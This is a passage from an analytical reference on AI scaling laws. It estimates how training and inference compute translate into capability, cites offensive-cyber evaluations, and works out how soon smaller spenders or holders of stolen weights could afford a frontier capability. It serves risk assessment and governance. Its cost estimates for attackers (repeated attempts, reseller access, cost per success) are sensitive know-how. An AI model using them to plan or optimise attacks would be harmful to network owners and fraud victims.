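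Extending these lines far is also risky. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local description because the slope can differ between ranges of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their own data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula fits the original runs well but becomes less accurate as runs get larger. At $2.25 per chip-hour, a billion dollars buys about 4 × 10^26 operations, over 100,000 times the largest budget in one of Hoffmann's main experiments. Long extrapolations can succeed, however. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

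### The argument that returns are very poor

*The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the research group Forethought, uses Kaplan's exponent to argue that AI scales badly. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Accuracy then grows as the twentieth root of compute, so the compute required grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy wanted. Computer scientists usually regard a problem as tractable if the computation it requires grows as some power of its size, but the power is rarely above three in practice.

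Ord adds that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of its predecessor, and that people would expect a visible improvement in almost anything given 70 times the resources. In his view, better algorithms don't change this, because they divide the compute needed for each level of accuracy by a constant and leave the exponent unchanged. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* surveys a case that supports him, where two newer training procedures reached the same loss with 1.3 to 1.4 times less compute but the exponent stayed at about 0.05.

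The twentieth power depends on leaving out the irreducible loss. Hoffmann's curve bends away from a straight line on a logarithmic chart because total loss can't fall below that limit. Ord says the bend makes the returns to compute worse, which is true for total loss. But a model is no less capable because it can't guess which of several equally good words a writer chose. Even so, halving the reducible error takes 90 times the compute.

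The more important reply, which Ord accepts, is that loss doesn't measure usefulness. He says the real-world effects of AI may scale much better than the technical measures do. If financial returns grow faster than spending, he writes, that would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Loss can also overstate how much a model has improved. In the discussion of a later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025), he imagines a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes, whose prediction error would keep falling even though its abilities had stopped improving.

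### Test scores of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, minus what guessing would earn. To remove the ceiling, they converted each score (y) into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). Then they fitted

log-odds = constant + b × log10(C) + period + developer + residual

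The period term represents methods that spread through the whole field between one release period and the next. The developer term represents what a company consistently does better than others with the same compute, and the residual represents everything specific to a single model.

With period and developer held fixed, b is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79, or 2.2. A model that gets 50% of the questions right would then get about 69%, and a model at 90% would get about 95%. The elasticity of the odds with respect to compute is 0.79 / ln(10) = 0.34. The elasticity of the score is 0.34 × (1 − y), where y is the score, which is 0.17 at a score of 50% and 0.03 at 90%.

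The standard error of b is 0.19, so values from about 0.4 to 1.2 are plausible, and a tenfold increase in compute might raise the model at 50% to anywhere from 60% to 76%. The estimate is also an average across models of different sizes, and b is lower for the larger ones. Among the major developers, it is 1.10 for the half of models with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more. At 0.47, a tenfold increase would raise 50% to only 61%. The lower figure deserves more weight for frontier models, though it comes from just 61 models.

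Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of frontier models to compute. The best score in their data rose from 30% (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 85% (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. The score gained 2.5 in log-odds. Compute alone would have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two developers 0.3. But GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute and developer would predict, and the change in the residual between the two models subtracted 1.3.

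This breakdown is more informative than the headline percentages. A logarithm has no natural zero, so the share of one model's score attributed to compute depends on the baseline chosen. Comparing two models avoids this problem. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores.

Much of the remaining variation comes from differences in efficiency. By the regression's estimates, small developers would have needed 60 times as much compute to match Microsoft's results, but only 2.3 times as much to match DeepSeek's. Efficiency varies almost as much within a single company. After allowing for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient in its use of compute as one at the 10th, and 186 times as efficient on difficult competition mathematics.

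These figures weaken the case for relying on budgets alone, because a 41-fold efficiency advantage more than offsets a tenfold difference in spending. With an unusually good recipe, the $100 million spender in the billion-dollar example could match an ordinary $1 billion model, at least on this test. Some of that efficiency may come from compute used to train other models, though. Mertens and colleagues count "teacher models" among a developer's advantages, and a model that learns from a stronger one benefits from compute that isn't included in its own total.

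Efficiency matters most well below the frontier. In early 2023, a major developer needed about 10^23.1 training operations to score 15% on MMLU-Pro. By the end of the period, a major developer's model reached that score with 10^21.4, a fiftieth as many. Including small developers makes the reduction nearly 8,000-fold. Shared methods and major developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the fiftyfold reduction. But 15% is a low score, and a dangerous capability would probably require a higher one.

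### The best score that a budget can reach

Someone planning misuse can pick the best of many models, so the average result for a given budget may understate the danger. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that only one model in fifty exceeds at each level of compute. It counts the compute used for pre-training, the long first phase of training, and uses scores measured after fine-tuning. The data cover about 7,000 models, mostly open-weight, and six benchmarks.

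On each benchmark, the attainable score follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 operations, that score is 83% for following instructions, 56% for MMLU-Pro, 54% for hard competition mathematics and 42% for graduate-level science questions. That much compute costs about $2.5 million at $2.25 per chip-hour, between the budgets of the $1 million and $10 million spenders.

Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curves to older models and tested them on newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the curve was within two percentage points of what they expected. For these abilities, the best performance achievable with a given amount of pre-training had hardly changed between periods. This seems to conflict with the fiftyfold fall in compute that Mertens and colleagues found. But their comparison begins in early 2023, and in their full regression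 all the shared progress came between the first and second periods and none between the second and third. The best models may also have been efficient already, while typical ones caught up.

Mathematics was the main exception. The attainable score of a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on hard competition problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept their advantage. Big spenders may therefore have a greater advantage in causing harms that depend on broad specialist knowledge than in causing harms that depend on reasoning.

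A small model can still take a lot of compute to train, because developers can train one with 13 billion parameters on a huge amount of text. When Zhang and colleagues sorted newer models by compute, the gains in mathematics came mostly from the models that used the most. Their measure leaves out compute spent after pre-training, which may account for part of those gains.

### The length of tasks

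METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, and it has no ceiling. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that it grows in proportion to compute.

Let Y be the time horizon, C the training compute and Q a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms, so that effective compute is Q × C. If the time horizon depends only on effective compute, then

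growth of Y = e × (growth of C + growth of Q)

where e is the elasticity at fixed algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also take compute. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard economic model of research, in which ideas get harder to find. In that model, algorithms eventually improve at r times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a budget that grows at rate g, the result is

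growth of Y = e × (1 + r) × g

METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, while compute has also grown at a steady rate. Both trends can hold only if e is constant, which makes the time horizon a power of effective compute. If the growth rate of compute then halved, the growth rate of the time horizon would halve too. OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, models would reach month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued.

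The derivation doesn't prove much by itself. If two quantities grow at steady rates, the ratio of those rates is constant whether or not one causes the other. The causal claim comes from assuming that only compute limits research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a period in which AI researchers improve AI quickly without more hardware.

They therefore tested the part about e. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, made with much the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred other time horizons from benchmark scores. This gave them 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. They let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level but required the same slope for all.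 That slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.906).

They estimate that e is 0.454. At that value, ten times the training compute multiplies task length by 2.8, and doubling task length takes 4.6 times the compute. This return is far better than the loss exponent implied and is direct evidence for the reply to Ord, though it comes from only two model families.

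The total elasticity, e × (1 + r), also includes the contribution of experiments. An earlier estimate puts r at 0.95 for OpenAI, which gives a total elasticity of 0.89. Ten times the compute for both training and research would then multiply task length by 7.7, assuming the research staff grows along with the compute. If staff numbers stayed the same, the total elasticity would be about 0.60, and task length would increase about fourfold.

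How far a smaller spender falls behind depends on whether it can learn the frontier developer's methods. If it can, the two differ only in training compute, and $1 million buys about 1/23 of the task length that $1 billion buys. If it has to discover everything itself, with a research budget a thousand times smaller, the fraction is closer to 1/450. Keeping methods secret would then widen the gap by a factor of about twenty. Some methods always spread, so the true fraction should lie between these two.

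### Reinforcement learning

These estimates mostly concern pre-training. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), and Ord argues that its returns are worse. He started from charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, 100 times the RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. A later chart that includes o1's successor, o3, fits this fairly well, showing accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. Letting the model think for longer can raise accuracy from 20% to 80% with only about 100 times the inference compute.

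Ord then compares RL with pre-training. Earlier work suggests that using 1,000 times the inference compute improves performance about as much as using 100 times the training compute, which is the increase from one GPT generation to the next. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same improvement, he concludes that matching that gain through RL would take a million times the RL compute.

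Developers' early gains from reinforcement learning (RL) added little to the cost of training, because RL started at about 1% of that cost. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected the other leading companies to have perhaps one more cheap increase left.

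Ord's numbers look less bleak when expressed as odds, as Mertens and colleagues do. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16. Over four tenfold increases in compute, the odds double with each increase, compared with a factor of 2.2 for training compute on MMLU-Pro. The tests are different, so this doesn't refute Ord, but it does mean that his gloomier conclusion depends on the chain of comparisons with pre-training, which he calls an educated guess.

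A reader who replied to him in February 2026 made two further objections. The first was that developers can train the next model on answers a model produces after long thought, so the compute spent on inference has a lasting benefit. The second was that comparisons between released models can't show how much RL contributed, because the underlying model and the test settings also changed.

Other evidence from 2026 is indirect. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models to their data, frontier progress looked less dependent on training compute, which fits Ord's view that much of the gain comes from inference. But METR's time horizons kept rising until the series ended with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026. If RL had stopped producing large gains for little extra compute by then, developers had found such gains elsewhere.

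### Errors to check for

The most common mistake is failing to account for release date. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so an analyst who fits a line through models from different years attributes the effect of both to compute. For example, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, which would suggest an elasticity of about 1, but Whitfill and colleagues found less than half of that within a model family. Analysts can avoid this mistake by comparing models from the same family or including release dates in the regression. Mertens and colleagues grouped release dates into three long periods, which could miss algorithmic progress within each period, but they got similar results with quarters and with monthly trends.

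For saturated benchmarks, on which the models already score near the maximum, a harder test is a better solution than log-odds. Log-odds only partly solve the problem because they make small errors in the test matter more near the top. An increase of one percentage point raises the log-odds about six times as much at 95% as at 50%.

A few inefficient models at the high-compute end can make the fitted line too flat. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, although by Hoffmann's rule the largest should have had much more data than the smallest. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. A line with a single slope then explained 95% of the variation, up from 91%. Letting the slope decline as compute grew raised this to 97%, so returns may really be falling. If they are, a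 slowdown in compute growth would delay AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

Companies often don't disclose how much compute they use, and outsiders' estimates can differ widely. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations for GPT-4.5, over four times Our World in Data's figure for GPT-6 Astra, a much later model. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is ten times too high, compute's contribution to the frontier gain falls from 2.9 to 2.1, and GPT-4.5 no longer looks so inefficient. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute estimates came from the same website, compute remained the main source of frontier progress.

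Time horizons also have problems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR lacked valid human timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR also assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found this nearly true overall, but among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are barely harder than the shorter ones. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

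An elasticity measured across that flat stretch would be too high for longer tasks. This may affect the 0.454 estimate, because GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes and those of the Llama and Qwen models are probably close to that. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But an analyst worried about operations lasting days should look for an elasticity measured on long tasks, or at least treat 0.454 as uncertain for tasks that long.

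### Estimates by measure

With algorithms held fixed, every elasticity estimated here is below 1. The table's last column shows what the estimates imply for a thousandfold cut in compute, which is the difference between the $1 billion and $1 million spenders. The task-length rows matter most for a harm that grows with the length of an operation, but they are based on the least data.

| Measure | Source | Estimate | Ten times the compute | A thousandth of the compute |
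|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | Kaplan and colleagues | Exponent 0.050 | 11% less error | 1.4 times the error |
| Reducible loss | Hoffmann and colleagues | Exponent 0.155 | 30% less error | 2.9 times the error |
| MMLU-Pro score, all models | Mertens and colleagues | 0.79 in log-odds per tenfold increase | 50% becomes 69% | 90% becomes 46% |
| MMLU-Pro score, major developers' larger models | Mertens and colleagues | 0.47 in log-odds per tenfold increase | 50% becomes 61% | 90% becomes 69% |
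| AIME score, RL compute only | Ord | About 0.7 in log-odds per tenfold increase | 50% becomes 67% | 90% becomes 53% |
| Task length, fixed algorithms | Whitfill and colleagues | Elasticity 0.454 | 2.8 times as long | 1/23 as long |
| Task length, with experiments and staff growing too | Whitfill and colleagues | Elasticity about 0.89 | 7.7 times as long | About 1/450 as long |

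## Adding the compute spent when a model is used

A trained model can often do better work if its user spends more on running it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. When its neural network picked moves without looking ahead, the program had an Elo rating of 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. When it ran the network thousands of times to explore possible moves, its rating was 5,185, far above any human's. A smaller spender may therefore be able to partly make up for having less training compute by spending more on each task.

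### How more tokens become better results

Researchers usually measure inference compute in tokens. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes between using tokens for one long attempt and for several shorter ones. In a long attempt, the model can plan, test an idea, read the result and fix its mistakes. With several attempts, it starts afresh each time, and the user keeps whatever works. A user can also run many agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) at once, giving each one part of a job or a different target. Together, the agents can handle more of the job or more targets, but no single agent gets better at its own task.

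If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. The chance at first rises almost in proportion to the number of attempts (an elasticity close to 1), then flattens as it nears 100%.

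The formula overestimates the score when a model's success rate varies widely between tasks. A model might score 5% because it solves a tenth of the tasks half the time and can't do the rest. Fifty attempts at every task would then raise its score to 10%, not the 92% the formula gives.

Repeated attempts also help only if someone can tell which one worked. That is easy with an exploit, software that breaks into a computer, because it either gets in or doesn't. But suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and the check passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Only a sixth of the answers that pass are right, and extra attempts don't change that fraction. In biology, checking an answer may take a laboratory experiment, which more tokens can't replace.

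AISI's results fit this pattern. The gains were largest in code, hacking and mathematics, where an agent can check its own work. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual allowance.

### What a logarithmic axis hides

For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), the institute and the security firm Irregular gave models much larger token allowances than usual, up to 50 million per attempt in AISI's case. AISI found that the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the allowance doubled. Charts of such results usually have a logarithmic cost axis, on which every doubling has the same width, so the line looks straight. Progress looks steady even though each step costs twice as much as the one before.

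AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The table extrapolates that line two steps further.

| Token allowance | Success rate | Extra tokens per extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | – |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 0.64 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 3.2 million |
| 250 million | 42.5% | 16 million |
| 1.25 billion | 55% | 80 million |

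In the last step, one more percentage point takes 125 times as many tokens as in the first. But the cost can still be small after a steep rise if it starts low enough. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If costs rose in proportion to the limit, an average run with the 1.25-billion-token limit would cost about $250.

Percentages need the same care. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, tested models on simulated attacks against a corporate network and an industrial control system. Raising the token allowance from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. A 59% improvement from ten times the tokens is an elasticity of only 0.2.

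### An elasticity for hacking tasks

A much higher figure comes from Lyptus Research, a not-for-profit AI safety group in Australia. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes how its researchers tested models on seven hacking benchmarks and had ten security professionals calibrate how long the tasks take people. With 2 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that 10 million tokens raised this to 10.5 hours. The elasticity is

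e = ln(10.5 / 3.1) / ln(10 / 2) = 1.22 / 1.61 = 0.76

At that rate, using ten times as many tokens multiplies task length by 5.7, and doubling task length takes 2.5 times as many tokens. Whitfill and colleagues estimated a lower exponent for training compute, 0.454.

The 0.76 elasticity comes from two measurements of one model, and the study's design may overstate the gain from the larger token allowance. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the study, Lyptus got the 10.5 hours by rerunning the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If so, the gain includes the benefit of a second try, which can be large. For example, a model that solves a task 29% of the time with one try would solve it about half the time with two. If the tokens from both tries are counted, the allowance rose sixfold and the elasticity is 0.68. An attacker who can retry benefits either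 way, but 0.76 would overstate the effect of a longer attempt alone.

The summary also lists no task longer than 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour figure is extrapolated from a fitted curve. The tasks are self-contained and have checkable answers, and tasks of this kind should gain most from extra tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* is a useful comparison because it didn't depend on reruns. AISI let each run continue, then counted a success as a failure at any allowance smaller than the number of tokens the run had used to reach it. Raising the allowance from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's time horizon at 80% success from about 40 minutes to 4 hours (an elasticity of 0.60), and the current frontier's from about 2 hours to 14 (0.65). The 14 hours is again an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set is 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is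 autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* For checkable hacking tasks at these allowances, an elasticity of 0.6 to 0.7 seems reasonable.

It may not stay that high. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a small allowance cuts off long tasks before the model can finish them. Raising the allowance lets the model keep working but doesn't make it any better at the work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from the gains from spending more compute than a task of that length normally needs. For those gains, it suggests that eight times the compute might double the time horizon where answers are easy to check. That would be an elasticity of a third, but the figure is a guess.

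### Where the gains level off

Evaluators have often given models enough tokens to reach a plateau and reported the score there. METR (2026) points out that this method fails if the score keeps rising, and describes the alternative of fixing a score and finding the minimum spending needed to reach it. For a threshold capability, that minimum is also more useful than a plateau score.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) collects public results on four benchmarks covering science, mathematics, long documents and very hard exam questions. Among models from each half-year, the best scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens. That number has generally grown over time, so newer models can make use of more tokens.

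But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a test's limits on time or on the number of steps can produce a plateau. The plateau may also apply only to single attempts. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr writes that the performance of a single attempt typically levels off, but that a larger number of shorter, independent attempts can match it. Ruiloba Portilla's data don't include repeated attempts.

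AISI expects performance on its simulated attacks to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't.

Even without a plateau, a single attempt can go on too long to be worth its cost. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As attempts are allowed to run longer, this falls at first because more of them succeed, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. A user who wants the most successes for the money would stop an unsuccessful attempt near the length where the cost per success is lowest and start again.

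### What an agent costs compared with a person

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart of time horizons and spending to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. At their most economical, the agents ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Near the limit of their abilities, they cost much more: Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour and o3 to $350. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour ones. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, in which case the most capable agents might at first be too expensive to use widely.

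Ord's figures are probably too high. He warned that the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates based on an older model. Dividing the spending limit by the time horizon is also a problem, because the limit has to cover occasional successes on very long tasks, which raise the time horizon, while a typical task costs far less.

More recent costs from security work are much lower. The $10 that AISI spent on an average hacking run would pay for five minutes of an engineer's time at Ord's rate. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports spending £13,000 on tokens in a month to look for weaknesses across nine government organisations, or about £1,400 per organisation. These sums exclude the cost of staff who set up the runs and checked the findings, but nothing in them suggests that running costs alone make capable hacking agents unaffordable.

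### Ord's argument about control

Ord wrote *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in early 2025, after reports that larger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains. He asked what would change if developers improved their models mainly by spending more compute on each use.

If a model needed much more compute for each task, its weights (trained parameters) would be worth less to someone who stole or downloaded them, because running the model would cost much more. If each task takes a hundred times the compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. Open-weight models would then be less useful and less dangerous.

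Rich users would get better answers. In Ord's account, people had become used to an assistant that cost about a dollar a day and was equally good for everyone. Then OpenAI began charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference compute.

Rules based on training compute would also miss part of what a model can do. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties above 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, used 10^26. Ord suggests a rule of thumb, with both kinds of compute counted in factors of ten:

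effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), even though its training fell below both thresholds. A regulator could count inference compute too, but would then be regulating how people use models as well as which models exist. Inference is also easier than training to spread over many data centres, which makes it harder to monitor.

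Ord's scenario has only partly come true, because training compute has kept growing, and anyone who steals a frontier model still avoids the large cost of training it.

Ruiloba Portilla tested the point about thresholds during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. By his estimate, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 10^1.4, or about 25, times as many tokens to reach the same score. The exponent nearly matches Ord's exchange rate, since 1 / 0.7 is about 1.4. However, the token counts he gives, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only about 14.

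Ruiloba Portilla and Ord disagree about how far inference compute can substitute for training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at every token allowance and that the gains from extra tokens leveled off, so he doubts that a 10^24 model could reach the 10^27 level. Ord had also noted that many methods plateau, but he expected developers to keep finding ways to delay the plateaus. This evidence suggests that training thresholds still identify the models with the highest potential, but a regulator should set them low enough to allow for what inference can add. Repeated attempts could add still more on tasks whose answers can be checked.

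### Cheaper running, rented compute and lucky attempts

A task that only rich users can afford today may not stay that expensive. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of AI abilities has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, although his estimates vary widely with the method. Even if costs fell by a tenth of that factor, or 7.3 times a year, a task that costs $5,000 today would cost under $700 in a year.

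An attacker also doesn't have to own the chips. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes a November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about recent attacks by AI agents. According to the warning, the weaknesses and tools were familiar, but attackers could now work more quickly and persistently at low cost, using cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Renting gives a provider the chance to check customers and notice misuse, but buying through a reseller can hide who the customer is.

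The need for technical skill may not restrict access much either. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND study that compared agents with people and reached the conclusion in its title. In AISI's simulated attacks, benefiting from a larger token allowance likewise required no particular technical skill.

The most relevant reply to Ord's argument is that an attacker may need only one success. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says attackers in cyberspace have long had this advantage because defenders have to protect everything. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed the simulated corporate attack in three of ten attempts. At that rate, five attempts would have an 83% chance of producing at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

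Attempts on a real network may not be independent, because a failed one can alert the defender. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the agents started with access. But an attacker who doesn't care which organisation they break into can try a different one each time.

### Harms that need one success and harms that need many copies

How much protection running costs give depends on how many times the attacker has to run the model. Ord's appendix approximates the compute used over a model's lifetime as

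C ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, d is the number of times people use the model and I is the number of tokens per use. With rough values for a GPT-4-level model (10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer), running it costs as much as pre-training it only after ten billion answers. Someone with a single question could spend trillions of tokens on it before the total rose noticeably.

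Suppose the $1 billion model needs $10 of tokens to carry out one dangerous task. The table compares this cost with that of models trained with less compute, using Ruiloba Portilla's estimate that a model needs 25 times the tokens for each tenfold cut in training compute. It also accounts for smaller models being cheaper to run, since by Hoffmann's rule a model with a tenth of the training budget is about a third as large.

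| Training budget | Tokens per task | Cost of one task | Cost of 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 | $10 | $100,000 |
| $100 million | 25 times as many | $80 | $800,000 |
| $10 million | 630 times as many | $630 | $6.3 million |
| $1 million | 16,000 times as many | $5,000 | $50 million |

These are best cases for the smaller spenders, because their models may hit a plateau first, and the $1 million model very probably would.

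Some harms need only one success, such as finding a way into a particular network or an unknown flaw in widely used software. If the smaller model can do the task at all, even $5,000 is little to pay. Producing a pathogen also takes only one success, but laboratory work limits how many attempts anyone can check.

Defrauding thousands of victims through long conversations requires many copies of a model, as does attacking thousands of networks in the same week. The running cost then grows in proportion to the number of targets. For 10,000 tasks, the $1 million spender would pay fifty times its training budget to run the model.

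Ord's claim that weights lose value without money to run them therefore holds best for these large operations. For a single task, someone with a copy of the $1 billion model avoids nearly the whole cost. Good weights also make each use cheaper. A task that would cost the $1 million spender $5,000 with its own model costs $10 with the copy, so $1 million would pay for 100,000 such tasks.

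## Working out when a smaller spender can afford the same capability

A smaller spender can make up part of a gap in training by running its model for longer. It can also wait, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. A budget that falls short today will eventually train a model as capable as today's billion-dollar model. How long that takes depends on how much more the frontier developer spent and how quickly training gets cheaper.

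### The catch-up formula

The following derivation is this reference's own. Suppose a frontier developer first reaches a dangerous capability with a training run that costs B. A smaller spender has B / r, where r is the ratio of the two budgets. If the same money buys g times as much effective compute every year, then after t years the smaller budget buys what

(B / r) × g^t

would have bought at the start. The smaller spender reaches the capability when this equals B, which happens when g^t = r. Taking logarithms gives

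t = ln(r) / ln(g)

The elasticity of capability with respect to compute doesn't affect when a smaller spender can afford a fixed level of capability. Two runs with the same effective compute produce equally capable models, whether capability rises steeply with compute or hardly at all. Evidence that returns to compute are high or low therefore can't show when that level of capability will spread. The frontier developer's later spending doesn't affect the timing either, because the developer has already passed that level.

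The 2025 paper on meek models assumed yearly gains of 1.4× from hardware and 2.8× from algorithms, so g = 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92. The table shows how long each smaller spender in the billion-dollar example would wait at that rate, a slower rate and a faster rate.

| Efficiency growth (g) | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 3.92 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 5.1 years |
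| 15 | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |

Within each row, each tenfold drop in budget adds the same delay, which is 1.7 years at g = 3.92. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 25 times as many tokens to reach the same capability. A spender who can afford those tokens avoids the 1.7-year wait, unless the model's performance plateaus first.

A smaller spender whose budget grows will reach the same capability sooner. If the $10 million spender doubles its budget every year, g becomes 7.84 and the wait falls from 3.4 years to 2.2. The frontier developer's budget growth should not be included in g. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold annual growth in effective compute at the frontier. A smaller spender on a fixed budget benefits only from the hardware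 and algorithm gains, so g is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, and the $10 million spender waits 3.1 years rather than the 2 years that tenfold growth would give.

### What elasticity does decide

On the day the smaller spender arrives, the frontier developer has a better model, and elasticity determines how much better. If the frontier budget keeps growing 3.57-fold a year, the developer then has

r × 3.57^t

times the smaller spender's effective compute, since both benefit equally from cheaper chips and better methods. For the $10 million spender, that is 100 × 3.57^3.37, or about 7,300. Raising this number to the power e gives the ratio of their capabilities. The table uses three values of e: the 0.155 from the loss exponent, the 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated for task length, and 1.

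| Smaller spender | Arrives after | Frontier budget by then | Ratio of effective compute | Capability ratio if e = 0.155 | If e = 0.454 | If e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.7 years | $8.5 billion | 85 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 85 |
| $10 million | 3.4 years | $73 billion | 7,300 | 4.0 | 57 | 7,300 |
| $1 million | 5.1 years | $620 billion | 620,000 | 7.9 | 430 | 620,000 |

A defender who relies on having the better model needs to know which of the last three columns applies. The choice of column hardly matters for a threshold capability, because the $10 million spender has it after 3.4 years in every case.

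Frontier budgets are growing at about the assumed rate. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But no company is likely to spend $620 billion on a training run in 2031, so the bottom row is an upper limit. If frontier budgets stopped growing today, in 3.4 years the developer would still have 100 times the $10 million spender's effective compute, and its model would be 2, 8 or 100 times as capable, depending on e.

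### The access effect and the performance effect

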